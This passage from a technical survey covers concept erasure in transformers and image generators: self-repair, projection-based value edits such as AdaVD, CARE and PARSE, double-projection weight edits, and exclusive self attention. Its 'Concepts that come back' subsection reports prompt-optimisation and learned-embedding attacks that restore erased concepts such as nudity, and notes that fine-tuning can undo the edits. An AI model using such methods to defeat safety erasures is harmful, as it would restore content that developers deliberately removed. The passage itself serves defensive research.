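In AION-1, either route could have restored spatial extent. Fitting a separate eraser for each token position could tell the two apart. If spatial extent still returned after the next attention layer, a nonlinear step must have restored it, either the input-dependent attention weights or the normalisation before them.

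### Self-repair

Later layers can also compensate for a missing component. While a Chinchilla model was completing facts such as which sport a person plays, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 with that layer's output on other prompts. Attention layer 20 then contributed more to the original answer than it had in the intact model. They named this the Hydra effect. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the compensation did not come from training with missing parts.

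Rushing and Nanda measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is its own contribution to the logit of the correct next token. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted the next token better without the head.

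The rescaling by normalisation described earlier accounts for part of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate this share at about 30%. They computed it as a fraction of the head's direct effect on each token, capped it between 0 and 100%, and advised readers to treat it as an indication that the effect exists. Rescaling can also produce self-repair by itself, since some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B show self-repair even though no later attention layer or MLP can compensate for them.

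Another part comes from components that normally remove the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama 7B, they removed a head near the end of the network and examined the neurons in the final MLP. On more than 40% of the tokens where the head mattered most, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible differ between texts. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

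Patrawala and colleagues saw a similar reversal between whole layers. When they removed a layer's entire contribution, the next layer, which normally opposes it, tended to write in the removed contribution's direction. The reversal was strongest in early layers, though they caution that this removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may follow from how transformers make predictions. If each layer improves the current prediction, a later head can do what an earlier one did not. Compensation would then need no dedicated backup system. This explanation remains speculative, and some self-repair may just be a side effect of unnatural inputs.

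Redundancy can look like self-repair. In AION-1, zeroing the first-block head that best encoded spatial extent changed the R² of redshift predictions by less than 0.002, even among the largest galaxies. No later component had to compensate for the missing head, because the other eleven heads in the block already contained much of the same information. A probe on their outputs predicted spatial extent with an R² of 0.771.

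These experiments mostly remove whole heads or layers and measure logits, so their figures do not carry over directly to erasing one concept. A projection removes much less, and the concept it removes may not directly affect the next token. But the mechanisms can still operate, because a later layer that normally subtracts a concept will subtract less once a projection has removed it.

### What erasing at one layer guarantees

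LEACE's guarantee against linear predictors covers the vectors used to fit the eraser, at the layer where it acts. The guarantee still holds after any later step that applies the same affine map to every input, such as multiplication by a fixed matrix. It no longer holds after the first nonlinear step, which in a transformer is usually the normalisation before the next attention layer or MLP.

If erasing a concept doesn't change a model's behaviour, a later layer may have restored the concept. Training a new probe after each layer can reveal this. A change in behaviour is also hard to attribute to the erased concept. After spatial extent was erased from AION-1, it became almost fully readable again in later blocks, but the edited model's redshift information fell further behind the intact model's in those same blocks.

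A nonlinear eraser might not solve the problem if it treated each token separately. Suppose the first token carries a random sign s and the second carries zs. Each token alone is independent of z, so even a nonlinear classifier could not detect the concept from either one. Now suppose the second token uses zs as its query and every token uses its own number as its key. The second token's score for the first is zs × s = z, and its score for itself is 1. Its attention weight on the first token is then 0.5 when z = 1 and 0.12 when z = −1. As in the earlier XOR example, the head can turn this difference into a signal that a linear probe can read.

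Later layers cannot restore a concept if the tokens' vectors are jointly independent of it and the layers receive no other input that depends on it. This condition is much stronger than the one LEACE guarantees. The nonlinear erasers described earlier, which edit one vector at a time, do not guarantee it either.

Erasing at every layer, as in concept scrubbing, limits how many later layers can use the concept if one layer restores it. But if the erasers act only at the start of each block, attention can restore the concept within a block, and an MLP that runs after attention can use it before the next eraser acts.

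## Attention blocks with a projection built in

Researchers have built projections into attention blocks mainly in text-to-image generators. Most of the methods below were developed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 generator that starts from random noise and removes it over a few dozen steps. A text encoder first turns the prompt into one vector per token. Each cross-attention layer then computes its queries from the image and its keys and values from the text, so the text affects the image only through weighted sums of value vectors. Editing the value vectors changes what the text contributes, while the keys still influence where in the image it contributes.

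### Removing Snoopy from the value vectors

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, introduced a method called AdaVD. To erase Snoopy, they run his name through the text encoder and copy the resulting vector into every token position except the start marker. The value matrix W_V turns each copy into a target vector t. In any later prompt, the value vector v at the same position becomes

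v − δ (tᵀv / ‖t‖²) t.

If δ is 1, this is the orthogonal projection that removes t. To erase several concepts at once, AdaVD projects out the span of their target vectors.

Suppose coordinate 1 represents a soft, rounded shape that Snoopy shares with a teddy bear, coordinate 2 represents what is unique to Snoopy, and coordinate 3 represents what is unique to the teddy bear. Let t = (3, 4, 0) be Snoopy's value vector and b = (3, 0, 4) the teddy bear's. With δ = 1, Snoopy's vector becomes zero. The teddy bear's vector loses 9/25 of t and becomes (1.92, −1.44, 4). Its shared-shape coordinate is 36% smaller, and its Snoopy coordinate, which was zero, is now negative.

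To limit this damage, AdaVD makes δ depend on the cosine between the two vectors:

δ = s / (1 + exp(−p(cos(t, v) − ε))).

The threshold ε sets how similar v must be to t for strong erasure, p sets how sharply δ rises near the threshold, and s sets the maximum value of δ. With s = 1, p = 20 and ε = 0.5, δ is almost 1 for Snoopy but only 0.06 for the teddy bear, whose cosine with t is 0.36. The teddy bear then becomes (2.94, −0.08, 4). Since δ depends on v, the edit is no longer linear, and no fixed matrix can replace it.

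Wang and colleagues tested the method on 80 prompt templates, with ten images per template for each concept. They measured erasure by the CLIP score, which is higher when an image matches its prompt better. For other concepts they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the images before and after erasure, which is 0 if the two sets have the same feature statistics. SPM and MACE are earlier methods that require training for each concept:

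| Method | Snoopy, CLIP score | Mickey Mouse, FID | SpongeBob, FID | Dog, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.51 | | | |
| SPM | 23.89 | 33.06 | 34.70 | 19.61 |
| MACE | 20.78 | 118.01 | 111.90 | 43.27 |
| AdaVD | 20.28 | 5.72 | 8.56 | 2.32 |

AdaVD erased Snoopy slightly more thoroughly than MACE and changed the other concepts far less. Erasing ten concepts and generating ten images took AdaVD 22 seconds and MACE 544 seconds.

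### The same edit in newer generators

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use joint attention, in which text and image tokens form one sequence and both supply keys and values. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-AdaVD*, extended the method to these models by editing only the text tokens' value vectors. They compared this choice with others while erasing Snoopy from FLUX:

| Vectors edited | Snoopy, CLIP score | Dog, FID | Cat, FID |
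|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.08 | | |
| Text values | 20.10 | 9.25 | 16.43 |
| Text keys | 27.14 | 23.48 | 26.69 |
| Text keys and values | 19.95 | 78.22 | 88.35 |
| Image values | 23.92 | 161.63 | 203.95 |

Editing the text keys barely removed Snoopy, and editing both the keys and the values damaged images of dogs and cats without erasing much more of Snoopy. Editing the image values could make the picture collapse, probably because these vectors contain everything already in the picture.

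Uni-AdaVD also gives each layer its own threshold ε, which improved both erasure and preservation compared with a fixed threshold of 0.5. With the fixed threshold, Snoopy's CLIP score was 24.99 and the FID for dogs was 34.56. Erasing during the first 6 of 30 denoising steps was enough to remove Snoopy, but starting after the sixth step did not reliably work.

The edit goes further than a projection when the scale s exceeds 1, which the method allows. At s = 5, one of the settings Zhou and colleagues tried, a value vector pointing exactly along t would be multiplied by about −4. Larger values of s removed Snoopy more thoroughly.

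They also erased nudity, using prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The figures are the number of detections by an automatic classifier:

| Generator | Unedited | AdaVD | Uni-AdaVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 406 | 95 | 26 |
| FLUX | 460 | 291 | 146 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 351 | 72 | 60 |
| Switti-AR | 86 | 60 | 31 |

The method also applies to Switti-AR, which generates images autoregressively, so it does not depend on diffusion. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Uni-AdaVD erased concepts more strongly than AdaVD but had a worse FID on ordinary captions (17.23 versus 11.10).

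### Protecting a list of concepts

The gate reduces damage to the teddy bear by erasing less whenever v differs from t. Another approach is to change the direction that the edit removes. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, do this with a method called CARE. They put the value vectors of M retained concepts in the rows of a matrix B and compute

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t.

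The edit is then v − δ(dᵀv/‖d‖²)d, with the same gate as in AdaVD. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that lie along directions where the retained concepts have large components.

If the teddy bear is the only retained concept, d is proportional to t − 9b/(25 + γ). A very large γ gives AdaVD's direction. With γ = 25 and δ = 1, the teddy bear's shared coordinate falls from 3 to 2.51, compared with 1.92 under AdaVD. As γ approaches 0, d approaches a multiple of

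t⊥ = t − 0.36b = (1.92, 4, −1.44),

which is perpendicular to b, so the edit leaves the teddy bear unchanged. Snoopy becomes 0.36b, a faint teddy bear. The earlier example of projecting out a probe had the same effect, turning the erased feature into a multiple of the kept one.

Retained concepts are exactly unchanged only in this limit, which CARE does not use in practice. When Upman and colleagues tried to erase the actor Bruce Lee, the erasure failed at γ = 0.1, where his CLIP score was about 30, close to the unedited model's 30.77. At γ = 0.2 the score was 17.19. They attribute the failure to protecting too much of what he shares with other people. Filling the bank with concepts related to him also weakened the erasure, raising his score to 22.88.

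When erasing Snoopy at γ = 0.5, CARE had a CLIP score of 19.42 for Snoopy and FIDs of 4.43 for Mickey Mouse, 7.42 for SpongeBob and 1.95 for dogs, all better than AdaVD's. But the CLIP score for SpongeBob prompts fell from 27.30 to 22.74 under CARE, compared with 27.25 under AdaVD. Such a large fall is hard to reconcile with an FID of 7.42, so the evidence that CARE preserves cartoon characters better is mixed. The results for celebrities are more consistent. With Bruce Lee erased, the FID for Tom Cruise was 5.89 under CARE and 13.11 under AdaVD, and Cruise's CLIP score barely changed under either method.

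CASE, the method in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026), makes a different compromise. Its subspaces come from activations recorded after attention has mixed the text tokens. If P_F and P_R are the orthogonal projections onto the unwanted and retained subspaces, the method uses the matrix closest to I − P_F that leaves the retained subspace unchanged:

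I − P_F(I − P_R).

In the example, this matrix leaves the teddy bear unchanged and shrinks Snoopy to 13% of its original length, the square of the cosine between them. Applying the matrix again would shrink Snoopy to 1.7%, so it isn't a projection.

#### Removing a ranked subspace

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* introduces PARSE, which removes many directions for one concept. Its search ranks the tokens in the text encoder's vocabulary by how closely their effect on denoising matches the target concept's. The generator has already made images for every token, and the search keeps the highest-ranked tokens whose images show the target. The value vectors of these tokens span the subspace to erase, and the rest of the vocabulary supplies the retained concepts.

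SPLINCE protects a task by making its projection oblique, whereas PARSE trims the erased subspace until it is perpendicular to the retained one. Let the columns of R and E be orthonormal bases of the retained and erased subspaces. PARSE replaces E with an orthonormal basis of the columns of (I − RRᵀ)E and applies

P = I − EEᵀ.

Every vector r in the retained subspace then satisfies Pr = r. When each subspace has one direction, P is the projection that removes t⊥, which is also CARE's limit with δ = 1.

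The retained bank contains about 40,000 tokens on average, but value vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have at most 1,280 entries. If the retained vectors spanned the whole space, I − RRᵀ would be zero and PARSE would erase nothing. The exact guarantee can therefore apply only to a smaller retained subspace, and many of the 40,000 tokens may lie partly outside it.

### Projecting the weights twice

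*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng et al., CVPR 2026) presents a way to change the key and value matrices themselves. An earlier method, UCE, fits new matrices by least squares, so preserved concepts can still shift. Double projection instead requires them to be preserved exactly.

Let W₀ be the original matrix and c the text embedding of the target. The first projection finds the part of c that lies in the span of some safe concepts. If these are the columns of S, the result is

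c* = S(SᵀS)⁺Sᵀc.

The second projection gives c⊥, the part of c perpendicular to every embedding on a list of concepts to preserve. The new matrix is

W = W₀ − W₀(c − c*)c⊥ᵀ/‖c⊥‖².

Since c⊥ᵀc = ‖c⊥‖², we have Wc = W₀c*, so the target now produces the output that c* used to produce. Any preserved embedding p has c⊥ᵀp = 0, so Wp = W₀p. The formula fails if c lies in the span of the preserved embeddings, because c⊥ is then zero. Exact erasure of feature directions has the same existence condition.

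If the safe concepts also lie in the preserved span, the edit is equivalent to applying an oblique projection to the input of W₀:

W = W₀P, where P = I − (c − c*)c⊥ᵀ/‖c⊥‖².

Choosing c* = 0 would remove the target's output. A nonzero replacement generally requires a smaller change to the weights and lets the generator produce something else in the target's place.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten ImageNet object classes, such as churches and garbage trucks, erasing one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4. An image classifier recognised the target in 85.9% of images before erasure, 7.8% after UCE and 0.8% after double projection. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell by 6.7 percentage points after UCE and 2.4 after double projection. The edit took about seven seconds.

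Preservation was imperfect because the text encoder adds information about word positions and mixes the tokens in a prompt, so the vector for "church" in a sentence differs from the embedding that the edit protects. In FLUX, Zhang and colleagues edited the embedding layers instead of the attention block, which avoids the position problem. After this edit, the target was recognisable in 1.0% of images, and accuracy on the other classes fell by 0.6 points.

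### Concepts that come back

A prompt can describe a concept without naming it. If every word in a description of Snoopy has a cosine of 0.36 with t, the gate in the example removes only 6% of each word's component along t, so the weighted sum keeps about 94% of that component. Zhou and colleagues found that meanings such as nudity are often spread across ordinary words, which helps explain why AdaVD still left 95 detections in Stable Diffusion 1.4. PARSE may also miss concepts that depend on a combination of words, because it searches single vocabulary tokens.

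Attackers can also search for an input that restores the concept. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* tested two such attacks. One optimises the words of a prompt, and the other learns a new token embedding from pictures of the target. These are the success rates after erasing garbage trucks from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the FID measured on captions from the COCO image collection:

| Method | Direct prompt | Optimised prompt | Learned embedding | FID |
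|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 92.0% | 97.1% | 14.23 |
| AdaVD | 0.0% | 49.7% | 95.5% | 14.93 |
| PARSE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.6% | 14.42 |

AdaVD blocked the name completely but hardly affected the learned embedding, so the model could still draw garbage trucks. To defend against such attacks, PARSE runs up to five rounds of its own. In each round, it learns an embedding that brings the target back, removes the parts of that embedding's value vector that lie in the retained or already erased subspaces, and, if the remainder is large enough, adds it to the erased subspace. These rounds resemble the attack in the fourth column, so the 8.6% may understate how well a different attack would work.

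Most of the gain came from the search for related tokens. Without the extra rounds, the learned embedding succeeded 13.0% of the time. Without the step that protects retained concepts, it succeeded 10.5% of the time and the FID was 14.55. Several other methods that erased garbage trucks also suppressed tow trucks, but the model could still generate tow trucks after PARSE.

Uni-AdaVD also resists attacks better than AdaVD. Across four kinds of attack on nudity erasure, the average success rate was 27.2% for Uni-AdaVD and 42.6% for AdaVD. For SalUn, a method that fine-tunes the generator, the rate was only 6.2%, but its FID on ordinary captions was worse, at 48.00 compared with 17.23 for Uni-AdaVD.

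Fine-tuning can also undo an edit to the weights. Suppose the edited matrix W is trained on an image whose caption has embedding p. If the loss gradient at the layer's output is e and the learning rate is η, a gradient step changes W by −ηepᵀ, so the output for the erased embedding c changes by −η(pᵀc)e. Training on pictures of Snoopy can restore the original output for c. Training on other subjects also shifts the output for c whenever their embeddings are not orthogonal to c, though not necessarily back towards Snoopy.

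AdaVD and CARE apply their edit while the model generates an image, so they can recompute the target vector after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues successfully used AdaVD on DreamShaper and other community versions of Stable Diffusion. Further training could still cause the image layers to draw Snoopy from other words, and anyone who controls the model's code can switch the projection off.

### Exclusive self attention

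A projection can also be part of a language model from the start of training, without removing any particular concept. Zhai (2026), in *Exclusive Self Attention*, adds one to every attention head. If y is the weighted sum of value vectors and v is the current token's own value vector, the head passes

z = y − (yᵀv)v/‖v‖²

to its output matrix. This is the edit that He and colleagues applied inside the heads of trained Qwen3 models, described earlier, but here the model learns with it in place.

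Zhai made the change because attention often repeats what a token already contains. In a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, the heads' weighted sums had a high average cosine similarity with the token's own value vector, especially in deeper layers. Heads gave substantial weight to the current token, and value vectors within a text tended to point in similar directions. The residual stream already carries the token's information forward, so Zhai proposed reserving attention for information from the token's context.

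In the earlier example of "she laughed", the value vectors were (2, 1) for "she" and (0, 1) for "laughed", and the weighted sum at "laughed" was (1.5, 1). Exclusive self attention removes the component along (0, 1), leaving (1.5, 0). The first coordinate, which represents gender, is unchanged. At "she", which can attend only to itself, the weighted sum equals its own value vector, so the output is zero.

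The removed direction changes with every token, head and layer, and the model needs no concept labels to compute it. The block can therefore leave a feature intact in one token's output and remove most of it from another's. A probe trained on the outputs might still detect gender, part of speech or any other concept, because the method does not make the class means equal.

The projection also gives a head a simple way to output zero. Attention weights must sum to one, so a standard head has to draw on some token even when no other token is useful. Under exclusive self attention, the head can put all its weight on the current token, which contributes only a multiple of v, and the projection removes it.

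Zhai trained models of three sizes on about 100 billion tokens. He and colleagues trained models separately with the same projection. These are average accuracies on eight benchmarks in Zhai's tests and six in those of He and colleagues:

| Study | Parameters | Standard attention | With the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai | 0.7 billion | 53.2% | 53.5% |
| Zhai | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 57.2% |
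| Zhai | 2.7 billion | 58.1% | 59.4% |
| He and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 58.5% | 59.2% |
| He and colleagues | 2.7 billion | 60.2% | 61.7% |

The gains are small, and scores on some benchmarks fell. On one set of yes-or-no questions, for example, Zhai's 1.3-billion-parameter model dropped from 65.5% to 62.3%. But both studies found a larger average gain at 2.7 billion parameters than at smaller sizes. Zhai also found that the improvement in training and validation loss grew as the training sequences lengthened from 512 to 16,384 tokens.

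Adding the projection to an already trained model lowers its accuracy instead. The average accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 73.4% to 63.4%, and, as with the smaller Qwen3 model discussed earlier, leaving each token's contribution to its own attention sum unedited avoided nearly all of the loss. Qwen3-30B-A3B evidently relied on that contribution, while models trained with the projection learned to work without it.

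The removed component is more than a copy of the token's own information, because it is the token's value vector v scaled by (yᵀv)/‖v‖², which depends on the other tokens. In *Improved Belief-Attention in Vision Tasks*, Zhang (2026) tested this by training image classifiers whose attention layers passed on only one of the two components. Both versions learned reasonably well, although the one with the perpendicular component did better. A classifier that received the unscaled value vectors learned almost nothing. Zhang therefore proposes sending the removed component through a separate set of weights instead of discarding it.

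### Erasing a memory slot in linear attention

Some linear attention models also have an erase step, but it removes an entry from memory instead of a feature from the output. These models store keys and values in a matrix S of fixed size, and a query q reads out Sᵀq. DeltaNet updates the memory by

S_t = (I − βkkᵀ)S_{t−1} + βkvᵀ,

where k is a key of length one and β is between 0 and 1. As β approaches 1, I − βkkᵀ approaches an orthogonal projection that clears whatever the memory held along k, and the second term writes a new value there. Suppose S has rows (2, 1) and (5, 3), k = (1, 0), and the first entry of each row represents gender. Clearing along k removes the first row, but the 5 in the second row stays. Erasing gender would instead mean multiplying S on the right by a projection that sets the first column to zero. A query perpendicular to k gets the same answer before and after the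 update, so old entries can still interfere with what it reads. Gupta, Das and Gupta (2026), in *The Query Knows What to Forget*, addressed this by adding a second erase direction based on the query. In two training runs on sequences of 2,048 tokens, this raised retrieval accuracy at about 8,000 tokens from 64.4% to 91.6% and from 50.6% to 84.2%.
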